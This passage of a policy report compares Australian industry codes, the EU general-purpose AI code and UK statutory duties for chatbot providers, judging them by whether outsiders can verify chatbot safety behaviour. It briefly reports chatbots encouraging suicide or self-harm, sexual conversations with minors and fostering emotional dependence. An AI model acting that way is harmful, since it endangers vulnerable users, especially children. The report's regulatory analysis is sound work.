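# Industry Codes and Statutory Duties of Care for Conversational AI Providers

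## What is compared and what counts as verification

A conversational AI provider is a company that offers the public a chatbot, a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Governments make these companies responsible for their users' safety in two main ways. Some let industry associations draft a code of safety rules, which a public regulator then approves and enforces. Others pass a statute that makes the provider directly responsible, through either a general duty of care or specific requirements. Australia was the leading example of the first approach until 25 November 2026, when its Parliament passed a statutory duty of care, and the regime that includes its chatbot codes is now being phased out. Both approaches can generate a lot of paperwork, so this report compares them by whether they lead a general-purpose chatbot to behave safely in a way that someone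 outside the company can check.

The laws address a fairly short list of harms. Legislators worry about sexual conversations with children and about chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm; *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, cites reports of such cases. They also worry about emotional dependence, where a person relies on the chatbot at the expense of other people, and about illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. Some of these situations make up a small share of use but still involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is about 1,500 people in each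 group for every million weekly users, with some overlap.

Chatbots are harder to check than most online services. Other people can usually see and report a harmful post on a social network. The UK Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (8 December 2026) points out that a chatbot talks to one person in private, often for hours, which makes trouble hard for parents to notice and regulators to find.

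Answers also vary from one run to the next. The language model behind a chatbot assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small, openly available models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always took the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it generated 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Commercial chatbots' answers also vary randomly, but these rates do not carry over to them because they run on larger models and often have extra filters.

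Providers also change their models often. OpenAI's autumn 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, raised its score on the company's own suicide and self-harm test to 91%, from 77% for a version that was only weeks old.

### Codes, duties and specific rules

Co-regulation is an arrangement in which industry drafts or helps draft rules that a public regulator approves and can enforce. The Australian industry code is the clearest case. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, must first ask industry to write a draft. If the draft offers what the Act calls appropriate community safeguards, the eSafety Commissioner may register it, which makes it binding on the whole sector. If the draft falls short, the Commissioner may instead write an industry standard, which is also binding. Parliament can strike down a standard but not a code. Fines for breaches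 run up to A$49.5 million. The power to write a standard gives the regulator some leverage over the drafting. While assessing one batch of codes, the Commissioner asked for guardrails on chatbots' behaviour with children and warned that mandatory standards would follow if industry's changes were not good enough.

A statutory duty of care is a general legal duty on a provider to assess foreseeable risks to users and take proportionate or reasonable steps against them. The phrase comes from the law of negligence, but in online safety law a regulator usually enforces the duty. Delia Rickard, who reviewed Australia's Online Safety Act for the government, recommended a duty "to take reasonable steps to address and prevent foreseeable harms" (quoted by the University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), the Australian Government's consultation paper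 that came before the bill, proposed that providers maintain effective "systems and processes" against serious harm. A provider would not be liable for a single harmful item, but frequent harmful items, or a failure to deal with them properly, could count as evidence of breach.

A design code is a set of standards for how a service must be designed for children. The best-known example is the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which covers matters such as default privacy settings, and so concerns how the product is built more than any particular reply. A specific statutory rule is a concrete requirement that the legislature writes into the act itself, such as that a companion chatbot must tell users they are talking to a machine. US states have relied heavily on such rules.

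A code of practice under the UK's Online Safety Act is a set of measures that Ofcom recommends for meeting the statutory duties, so it is not an industry code. It comes with a safe harbour, which means the law treats a provider who follows the approved measures as having met the wider duty.

The instruments differ on several largely unrelated questions. The table shows the usual pattern, but every row has exceptions.

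| Instrument | Who writes it | How specific it is | Who checks | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry code | Industry associations, subject to the regulator's approval | Detailed measures for one sector | The regulator | The regulator |
| Statutory duty of care | The legislature, with detail from a regulator or minister | General | The provider first, through its own risk assessment, then the regulator | Usually the regulator |
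| Design code | A regulator, under a statute | Standards that leave room for judgement | The regulator | Usually the regulator |
| Specific statutory rule | The legislature | Narrow and concrete | A regulator or attorney general, and sometimes anyone who opens the chatbot | A public authority, and in some US states an injured person |

In the last two columns, a transparency notice is a regulator's legal demand that a company answer questions about its safety measures. A private right of action allows an injured person, and not only a regulator, to sue for breach of a statute. These lawsuits can compensate injured people and force a company to make internal records public, which lets people other than the regulator check what the company does.

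In practice, regimes combine codes and duties, so the difference between the two approaches is a matter of degree. In its consultation paper, the Australian Government proposed adding a general duty, keeping the existing codes and standards as a baseline, and letting the minister make binding rules on how to comply. The UK has a duty in the Online Safety Act and long lists of measures in Ofcom's codes of practice.

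On 3 November 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard the old argument over where to sit on that scale. In its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript the witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct, Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, defended the duty of care on the ground that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. Lorna Woods, an internet law professor who helped to develop the idea of the duty, agreed, but she also observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on things the Act names, such as takedown systems and age verification (one form of age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age). Both witnesses admitted to some bias in favour of a law they had helped to bring about, which makes Woods's observation more telling than Wright's defence. If a regulator mostly enforces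 the parts of a general duty that the legislature has spelled out, the duty works in practice rather like a list, and the promised flexibility depends on how willing the regulator is to go beyond those parts.

### Evidence of procedure, behaviour and outcome

Providers and their critics can use quite different kinds of evidence to argue over compliance. Process evidence shows that a provider carried out a procedure, such as a risk assessment. A typical example is a published protocol for what the chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide. A regulator can confirm in minutes that the protocol exists, but learns very little from it about what the chatbot will write in an actual conversation.

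Behavioural evidence shows what a chatbot says or does when someone tests or observes it. For example, a tester might open an account as a fourteen-year-old, send a message that hints at self-harm and save the reply. Outcome evidence shows whether users were exposed to less harm. An example is the share of teenage users whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt themselves, measured before and after a new rule.

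The laws are meant to improve outcomes, but it is hard to tell whether they caused a given change. A rate of harm can fall because the law worked or because the provider released a better model for commercial reasons. It can also stay flat while the law works. Wright defended the Online Safety Act on this ground before the Communications and Digital Committee, saying that children's exposure to harmful content might be holding steady because the harms are multiplying and the Act is keeping pace. That may be right, but no survey of exposure alone could show it to be wrong.

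The cases are also hard to find. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in a million. A detector that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would find 495 real cases and about 10,000 false ones per million messages, or roughly twenty false alarms for each real case. Small changes in the detector therefore change the reported rate a good deal, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own numbers. Outsiders cannot measure the rate without access to the conversations.

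Behavioural evidence is therefore the kind that outsiders can collect most easily, but providers hold most of it, and what they publish is hard to use. OpenAI's 91% came from more than 1,000 difficult conversations that it chose because the model was likely to fail on them, so it does not mean that the model responds badly in 9% of real conversations about suicide. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good answer. The clinicians it hired agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable between 71% and 77% of the time, so even an honest test would have some uncertainty in its results.

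A chatbot's safety behaviour is verifiable if someone other than its provider can test it, repeat the test and compare the result with a stated requirement. The following sections measure each regime against this standard. OpenAI's result may well describe a real improvement, but it does not meet the standard because the company ran the tests internally and marked them against its own requirements.

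The "stated requirement" depends on the form of the law. If a rule requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, the tester knows what to look for. A duty to maintain reasonable systems calls first for evidence of process, such as risk assessments, reviews and perhaps an audit. Under the Australian proposal, frequent harmful replies could help to prove a breach, but the government did not set a numerical threshold for "frequent". A tester who found that a chatbot failed once in 200 conversations would have solid behavioural evidence but could not tell from the duty alone whether the provider had broken the law. A regulator could still fill that gap under a general duty by issuing a binding rule or a code.

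### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot *n* messages about self-harm and every reply is safe. How safe is the chatbot? Let *p* be the unknown chance that any one reply is a failure. The chance that one test comes out clean is 1 − *p*, and if the tests are independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so lucky a run would happen only one time in twenty:

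(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*.

Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a zero complication rate or had not yet had a disaster themselves. They said it was valid for more than 30 cases. The rule gives the following results for chatbots.

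| Clean tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million sensitive conversations, if the true rate sits at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate could be far below this upper bound, or even zero, and cannot be determined from the clean run. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

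If a chatbot fails in 0.01% of sensitive conversations, a tester who sends 300 messages has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure. Over a million such conversations, the same chatbot will fail about 100 times. At the rate OpenAI estimated for signs of suicidal planning, a service with about 670 million weekly users would reach a million sensitive conversations every week. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, described the same mismatch between testing and use from the developer's side, comparing evaluations of hundreds or thousands of questions with billions of queries a day in use.

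This reasoning depends on three assumptions, each of which is hard to meet when testing chatbots. One is that the tests are independent. Sending one message 300 times gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for that message. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and repeats each ten times, and the chatbot tends to handle a given scenario the same way every time, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 300, and the upper bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

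The prompts must also resemble what real users write. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of their harmful questions 25 times without using trickery. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries with the original wording and more than once in four with the worst rewording. This is the most extreme result from 25 rewordings on a small model, but a test set with one phrasing per topic could miss such a gap. Their experiments also used single messages, whereas the conversations that worry governments can last for hours.

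Finally, the model must stay the same. OpenAI's jump from 77% to 91% was an improvement, but an outsider's careful study of the older model would have described a product that ChatGPT's users no longer had by default. An update could as easily lower the figure.

Better statistical methods can get more information from a small sample. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, measured how likely each test question was to draw out a bad answer and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They needed between a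 twentieth and a tenth of the usual number of samples. Their method requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and the most efficient versions of Jones and colleagues' measurements require the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Providers have both, but a regulator or university testing a closed commercial product through its ordinary chat window generally has neither, unless the law obliges the company to hand them over or let an auditor in.

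Some requirements don't have this problem. If ordinary software displays a notice at the start of every session, a tester can check it in a few sessions because the display isn't random. Narrow statutory rules often concern features like this, which makes the rules easy to verify, but these may be the features that matter least to a person in distress.

### Four test services

Before anyone can ask how well a law works on a chatbot, there is the matter of whether the law applies. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that its provider offers for many uses, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A companion chatbot is one that a provider designs, or a person uses, to sustain a personal relationship with the user, though each law defines it differently. The sections on each regime will sort the same four imaginary services:

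1. a general-purpose assistant that can search the web;
2. the same assistant without web search, and with no way for users to share its output with each other on the service;
3. a companion app;
4. a chatbot inside a social network.

The first two could run on the same model and give the same reply to the same desperate message, but UK law has treated them differently. The Online Safety Act imposes duties on services that search several websites or databases, let users share content with each other, or publish pornography. Ofcom confirmed in December 2025 that a chatbot that does none of these falls outside the Act.

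The fourth service is on the list because of Grok, an xAI chatbot that people can use within the social network X or as a separate product. In early 2026 Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images that Grok had made, but decided against investigating xAI over the standalone version. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argued that "loophole" is too mild a word for this gap, because the Act's definitions of a service leave out the core of what a chatbot does.

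Companion apps are hard to define. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, a summary of Ofcom research, reports that 81% of 11 to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, and that about 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or for someone to talk to. Children can also use general-purpose assistants this way. A law that defines companion apps by how providers design or market them can miss those conversations, while one that defines them by how people use them may cover nearly every assistant on the market.

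## Co-regulatory codes in Australia and the EU

Australia and the European Union have both let people outside government draft rules for AI companies under a regulator's supervision. In Australia, industry associations wrote binding rules on what chatbots may produce for children. In the EU, independent experts wrote a voluntary code for the companies that build the largest AI models. Australia's Parliament has since voted to replace its system, but the chatbot codes still show what an industry will agree to and what a regulator can get it to change.

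### How an Australian code is made

A code begins when the eSafety Commissioner sends industry associations a formal notice asking them to write one. The Age-Restricted Material Codes, which matter most for chatbots, cover content that adults may lawfully see but children should not, such as pornography and material that encourages self-harm. According to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant sent notices on 1 July 2024 to five associations, which represent companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. A position paper sent with the notices suggested specific measures.

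The associations published drafts and took public comments from 22 October to 22 November 2024. The finished codes were due by 19 December, but the Commissioner extended the deadline twice at the associations' request, and they submitted the codes on 28 February and 27 March 2025. She then had to decide whether each code provided "appropriate community safeguards", which is largely a matter of judgement. In April she told the associations that, in her preliminary view, the drafts did not meet this requirement.

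eSafety published her reasons in May. The drafts left parents to switch on protections that she thought should be on by default. Several important codes lacked age assurance, so a service could not be confident that its protections for children would reach any actual children. The drafts also did too little about chatbots that simulate sexual interactions with minors. Jennifer Duxbury of Digi, one of the drafting associations, had defended the proposals in Cyber Daily as practical and scalable, and said that they included age assurance. The two accounts are compatible, because Inman Grant objected to gaps in particular codes and did not say that age checks were missing everywhere.

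The associations submitted revised drafts on 20 May. On 27 June the Commissioner registered three codes, for search engines, hosting services and internet providers, and these came into force on 27 December 2025. She held back the other six. One of her main remaining concerns was that the rules on companion chatbots did not cover companion features inside social networks and messaging services. The associations submitted final drafts on 4 July. She registered the six codes on 9 September, and they came into force on 9 March 2026.

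She won specific rules for chatbots in the registered codes. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) requires a social network to carry out a separate risk assessment for any companion chatbot feature. eSafety's *Schedule 5 Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers messaging and gaming services, also treats these features separately from the rest of the service. Providers of the highest-risk chatbots must check users' ages. eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), which contains the terms common to all the codes, does not allow them to rely only on asking users how old they are. Acceptable methods include photo identification, credit card checks and software that estimates age from a face.

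Under the Australian Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021), if the Commissioner refuses to register a code, only the association that wrote it can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review her decision. The Act's list of reviewable decisions does not include a decision to register a code, so a parents' group that found a registered code too weak could not ask the Tribunal to review that decision.

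### What a chatbot provider must do

Most standalone chatbots fall under eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which four of the associations drafted. "Designated internet service" is a catch-all for websites and apps that are neither social networks nor messaging services. The code's chatbot rules apply to what it calls a high impact generative AI service, meaning one that lets users produce material with machine learning and that can generate any of five restricted kinds:

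- online pornography
- high-impact sexually explicit material, which includes written descriptions
- self-harm material, which encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders
- high-impact violence
- instructions for seriously injuring or killing someone

The definition depends on what the software can produce, so it can cover a general-purpose assistant as easily as a companion app. However, a service falls outside these rules if its controls make the risk of generating restricted material "immaterial". In its guidance for companies, *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), the regulator eSafety says the consequences of such material are almost always significant, so a risk is immaterial only if its likelihood is very low. It expects a general-purpose model to have filters on its training data, users' prompts and outputs. It also warns that even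 services that clearly prohibit this material usually carry some risk that people will get round the safeguards.

This exception sensibly rewards providers that build good filters, but it is difficult to prove that the filters are good enough. Neither the code nor the guidance quantifies "very low", and the provider makes the first assessment itself. By the rule of three, a provider would need about 30,000 tests that produce no restricted material to show that such material appears in fewer than one in 10,000 replies. It could satisfy the code's wording with far less evidence, or with a written argument about its filters. A service that qualifies for the exception must still do a general risk assessment, and its remaining duties depend on the result.

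A provider covered by the definition rates its service separately for each kind of restricted material, according to the risk that Australian children will generate it. High risk puts the service in Tier 1, moderate risk in Tier 2 and low risk in Tier 3. The provider must record its method and reasons, and must consider factors such as the ages of its users, its terms of use and how many children have active accounts. A service built mainly to generate one kind of restricted material is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind.

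| Subject | Tier 1 (high risk) | Tier 2 (moderate risk) | Tier 3 (low risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | Check age before giving access to the service or the material | Check age, or block the material for everyone | No specific measure |
| Testing | Test whether the age checks work | Test the model regularly and fix problems, if the provider chose blocking | No specific measure |
| Crisis support | Keep a safety page that includes how to contact counselling services | No specific measure | No specific measure |
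| Reporting | Report to eSafety on request, and refer serious unresolved complaints to it | Report to eSafety on request | No specific measure |

Services in Tiers 1 and 2 must also let users report restricted material, publish an explanation of how they protect children, employ enough qualified safety staff and tell eSafety about changes that significantly affect the risk.

The duty to test a model applies to moderate-risk services but not to high-risk ones. A companion app that can produce explicit sexual conversation may comply by keeping children out, and the code then does not require its provider to examine what it writes to adults. This is consistent with the codes' purpose of protecting children from adult material, but it means that protecting children from the riskiest chatbots depends on the age check. If a fifteen-year-old gets past it, the code does not require the provider to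 have tested how the chatbot behaves. The common terms add that the fact that some users get around an age check does not by itself prove the check was inappropriate.

The rule on crisis support is also limited. A Tier 1 provider must keep counselling contacts somewhere on or through its service, but the chatbot measures do not require the chatbot to offer them when a user mentions suicide. Search engines have a stricter rule. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains that the first result for a search related to suicide or disordered eating must be a referral to mental health support. Anyone can check this in a minute by running a search. Finding the counselling page on a chatbot service would be just as quick, but it would not show how the chatbot replies to a person in distress.

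The codes also do not deal with emotional dependence. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compared the text of the Australian code for designated internet services with the New York and California laws on companion chatbots and with OpenAI's own policies. They judged Australia strong on what they call "locks and blocks" (age gates and content filters) and very strong on accountability, but thought it needed measures against unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. This gap exists partly because the codes regulate "material", using categories from Australia's classification scheme for films, publications and games. A chatbot can make a lonely person dependent on it without producing any material that would be restricted under that scheme.

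### Unlawful material

Older rules cover content that is illegal or close to it, chiefly child sexual exploitation material and material promoting terrorism. The Commissioner refused two of the codes that industry drafted for this content and announced that eSafety would write standards for the sectors they covered instead (Medianet, 2023). The two standards came into force on 22 December 2024. One covers designated internet services, including generative AI.

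eSafety's guidance sets out the main duty under these standards. Certain providers must have systems and processes that effectively disrupt and deter attempts to use a service to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Suggested methods include blocking search terms, machine-learning detection and warnings to users. The duty covers new material as well as known images, which matters for generative AI because almost everything it produces is new. Here too, a generative AI service escapes the high-impact category if its risk of producing the relevant material is immaterial. eSafety has already enforced this set of rules, against a UK company whose service created fake nude images, as AEI's *Australian regulator takes aim at chatbots* notes.

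The standard for designated internet services puts its heaviest AI obligations on companies that offer a risky service to the public and on platforms that distribute models. A developer that only supplies a model to other businesses falls automatically into the lowest tier.

### Where the four test services fall

In Australia, the provider of the general-purpose assistant most likely has the same duties whether or not the assistant has web search. When a service could fit several of the age-restricted codes, the provider follows the one closest to the service's predominant purpose. For an assistant that writes, explains and converses, this is probably the designated internet services code, so web search matters much less than it does under the UK's Online Safety Act. If the product were mainly a search engine with AI summaries, the search code would apply, and the provider would have to explain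 how those summaries protect children from pornography and high-impact violence, and work on reducing the risks of AI-generated material. In either form, the assistant is exempt from the chatbot measures if its provider can defend the claim that its risk is immaterial.

The companion app also falls under the designated internet services code, which expressly includes companion chatbots that meet the general definition. eSafety's guidance treats interactive services such as virtual girlfriend apps as more likely to be high-risk, which means many of these apps will probably have to check users' ages.

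Chatbots built into social networks are the hardest to classify. The social media code's companion rules apply only to a feature that can generate restricted material and is "designed to simulate personal relationships through human-like conversations". A note mentions friendship and intimate partnership as relationships of this kind, and distinguishes such features from productivity assistants. A provider could therefore argue that its built-in assistant is for answering questions, even if teenagers use it as a friend. eSafety's guidance suggests at one point that any social network with generative AI capable of producing high-impact material must follow the companion rules, but it then quotes the narrower definition, which is the one that binds companies.

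### What eSafety can inspect

The codes give eSafety several ways to obtain process evidence. A provider must document its risk assessment and is expected to keep records of its compliance measures for two years. On request, it must tell eSafety which risk tier it chose and why. If a provider says a measure is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable, eSafety can ask for a written justification and an account of what it did instead.

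The Code report is the fullest document. In it, a provider in Tier 1 or 2 lists the steps it has taken, describes its risk assessment and explains why its steps are appropriate. eSafety may ask for a report at most once a year, and the first cannot be due until the code has been in effect for twelve months. For standalone chatbots that date is 9 March 2027, so no provider has yet had to submit one. eSafety must keep confidential anything in the report that the provider marks as such. eSafety has been able to question chatbot companies sooner by using transparency notices.

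Behavioural evidence can also come from other sources. eSafety can demand documents in an investigation and directly examine how a service works. In its guidance, it also welcomes complaints from researchers and civil society groups. But under the common terms, the presence of restricted material on a service, or a user's exposure to it, does not in itself establish a breach. A tester who recorded a chatbot giving a child instructions for self-harm would have good grounds for a complaint, but eSafety would then have to show that the provider's systems were inadequate. Under the common terms, it can sometimes be reasonable for a provider to take no steps to implement a measure.

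Only one of the designated internet services code's chatbot measures, the Tier 2 option in the table above, requires a provider to test what its model can generate. The provider does the testing itself, and the measure sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark. It also doesn't require the provider to publish the results or let an outsider repeat the tests. Fraser and colleagues' praise for Australian accountability is fair if accountability means that a company must explain itself to a regulator. But the chatbot codes do poorly when judged on verifiable safety behaviour, because most of what an outsider can check is whether a page, a reporting button or an age gate exists.

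### What a breach can cost

Chatbot providers are generally companies, so the relevant maximum penalty was A$49.5 million. The Act sets the maximum at 30,000 penalty units, which came to A$9.9 million at A$330 a unit, and a court can order a corporation to pay up to five times that amount. Published figures differ because only some include this multiplier. The law firm HSF Kramer gives A$9.9 million for failing to comply with a code, whereas eSafety gives A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply. An earlier note on the Act's penalties by HSF Kramer (2024) gave both figures.

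The penalty unit rose to A$364 on 1 July 2026, according to Commercial Building Disclosure's *Penalty unit increase 1 July 2026*, a notice from a government energy-efficiency programme that uses the same unit. This raises the corporate maximum to A$54.6 million for later conduct.

eSafety's wording is also more precise about what a company can be fined for. If a provider breaches a code, eSafety can direct it to comply, and a court can impose the penalty if it disobeys. A breach of a standard can lead to penalty proceedings without that intermediate step. A chatbot provider that ignores a code and then obeys the direction may therefore pay nothing, and it can also ask the tribunal to review the direction. In extreme cases the Federal Court can order a service to stop operating in Australia, but only if it has broken the rules at least twice in twelve months and poses a significant risk to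 the community.

The codes also gave companies time to adapt. In the first year after registration, a provider with reasonable grounds for falling short was not in breach if it could satisfy eSafety that it was working towards compliance. For chatbots, this period ended on 9 September 2026. eSafety's fact sheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes* lists chatbots that can generate sexually explicit and other harmful material among the regulator's first priorities for 2026. In it, eSafety also says it will pursue systemic failures more than single incidents.

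### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to the models on which chatbots run. It supplements the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which has imposed duties on providers of these models since 2 August 2025. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. The Act states these duties briefly and leaves much of the detail to the Code.

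Companies had less control over the drafting than in Australia. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Under the Act, the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, a threat much like the Australian one.

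The Code is voluntary, which is its main legal difference from an Australian industry code. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same statutory duties and must show the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way. The Code is weaker than a full safe harbour because following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Act gives a formal presumption of compliance only to companies that follow harmonised European technical standards.

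Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every systemic-risk model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, which does not describe one teenager's attachment to a chatbot. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. A provider could conclude that emotional dependence across millions of users is one, but the chapter does not list dependence among the risks that every signatory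 must assess.

The EU code's rules on testing go considerably further than Australia's. Before releasing a model, a signatory must run state-of-the-art evaluations and describe the results in a report to the AI Office. It must also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and when the company has searched early and properly for qualified evaluators but found none. The AI Office sees the full report, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

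The Commission also has statutory powers that apply whether or not a provider signed the code. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require access to the model for that purpose. Since 2 August 2026, it can also fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, that power is only four months old. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

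All four test services could run on a model that the Code covers, and the Code would then treat them alike. Its duties fall on the company that provides the model, even if another company runs the companion app and sets the chatbot's personality. The service itself faces a much lighter rule. Fraser and colleagues note that the AI Act treated companion chatbots as low-risk, with only basic transparency obligations under Article 50, which requires chatbots to tell users they are dealing with a machine.

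The EU has outside testers evaluate models, but mainly for catastrophic risks. A good result on a bioweapons test is weak evidence of how a chatbot will answer a child who wants to lose weight dangerously fast. Australia's codes address that kind of conversation fairly directly but leave the testing to the company. A regulator could combine the EU's outside evaluators with Australia's list of restricted content, but neither code does so.

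### Arguments for and against codes

Inman Grant presented the Australian codes as proof that co-regulation can work. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, she said they represent "what the technology industry itself considers to be proportionate and feasible". Companies that have agreed a measure is feasible will find it harder to claim later that they cannot carry it out. Digi's Duxbury likewise said in AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* that the codes would give families stronger protections while preserving the benefits of digital services.

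Supporters can also point to speed, since the Commissioner raised the problem of companion chatbots inside other services in June 2025 and a registered rule addressed it by September. The whole process took much longer, according to the dates in eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* and its later announcements.

| Australian rules | Notice to industry | Registered | In force | Time from notice to force |
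|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful material: first five codes | April 2022 | June 2023 | December 2023 | 20 months |
| Unlawful material: search engine code | April 2022 | September 2023 | March 2024 | 23 months |
| Unlawful material: two standards by eSafety | April 2022 | June 2024 | December 2024 | 32 months |
| Age-restricted material: first three codes | July 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 18 months |
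| Age-restricted material: other six codes | July 2024 | September 2025 | March 2026 | 20 months |

The standards took a year longer than the first codes on the same subject. eSafety could begin the standards only after industry had drafted codes, received an extension and failed the test, so the delay doesn't show that regulators write slowly. It does support the case for accepting an adequate industry draft. It also weakens the Commissioner's bargaining position, because both sides know that if she rejects a draft, children will wait longer for any protection.

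Technical knowledge is another advantage of having industry draft the rules. In the designated internet services code, the drafters understood that a small company building on someone else's model may be unable to alter it, so they let such companies rely on other safeguards. A regulator might have missed this problem. The drafters also used their knowledge to write the immaterial-risk exception and the provision that restricted content does not in itself prove a breach. Both are defensible, since no filter is perfect, but they make it harder for an outsider to prove that a company broke the rules.

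The Commissioner's veto is the best answer to the worry that industry sets the codes' starting point. She rejected the first versions, and the final ones were stricter on age checks and companion features. But a veto works best against faults that the regulator notices and is willing to delay the codes to fix. The final chatbot rules don't require providers to respond well to a user in crisis or to undergo outside testing.

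Drafting by associations may also favour their larger members. Mark Nottingham, who works on internet standards, made this criticism of the earlier drafts on unlawful material. He pointed out that the codes bind everyone who runs a relevant service, including individuals and community groups, while the proposed risk tiers suited the big platforms. Small providers can object during public consultation, but the associations run it and decide what to do with the comments.

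Parliament also had little say over the rules that industry wrote. Because it cannot strike down a code, these rules received less democratic scrutiny than a standard from the regulator would have. In August 2025, two months after the Commissioner registered the search engine code, the Senate referred the code's implementation to a committee. Defenders of this arrangement can reply that Parliament chose it when it passed the Act and remained free to change it.

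The same associations were due to coordinate the first review of the codes after two years of operation, which for the chatbot rules meant March 2028. Parliament voted for a statutory duty of care more than a year before that date.

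## The UK's statutory duties and children's design code

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives companies a general duty to assess and reduce the risks on their services, and Ofcom publishes codes of practice that explain how they can do so. A separate design code, based on data protection law, governs how online services use children's personal information. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks and search engines, so it covers some chatbots but not others. The government is now consulting on how to regulate the rest.

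### The Online Safety Act step by step

A company first works out whether the Act applies to its service. The Act can apply to foreign companies if their services have links with the UK.

The company must then assess its risks. If its users can share content with each other, section 9 requires it to estimate how likely they are to encounter illegal content. It must also consider how people might use the service to commit "priority offences", a list of serious crimes that includes terrorism and child sexual abuse. Search services have a similar duty. Providers must keep the assessment up to date and repeat it before any significant change to the service. Replacing a chatbot's model seems to be such a change, but the provider decides that first.

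The illegal-content duties require a social network to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, and to remove illegal content quickly once it knows about it. A search service must minimise the risk that people encounter such content in its results. What counts as proportionate depends on the risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. These duties have applied since March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026).

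If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also assess the risk from content that is legal for adults but harmful to children. The strictest duties concern pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A social network that allows such material must use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from it, and just asking users their age does not qualify. The age assurance duties took effect at the end of July 2025.

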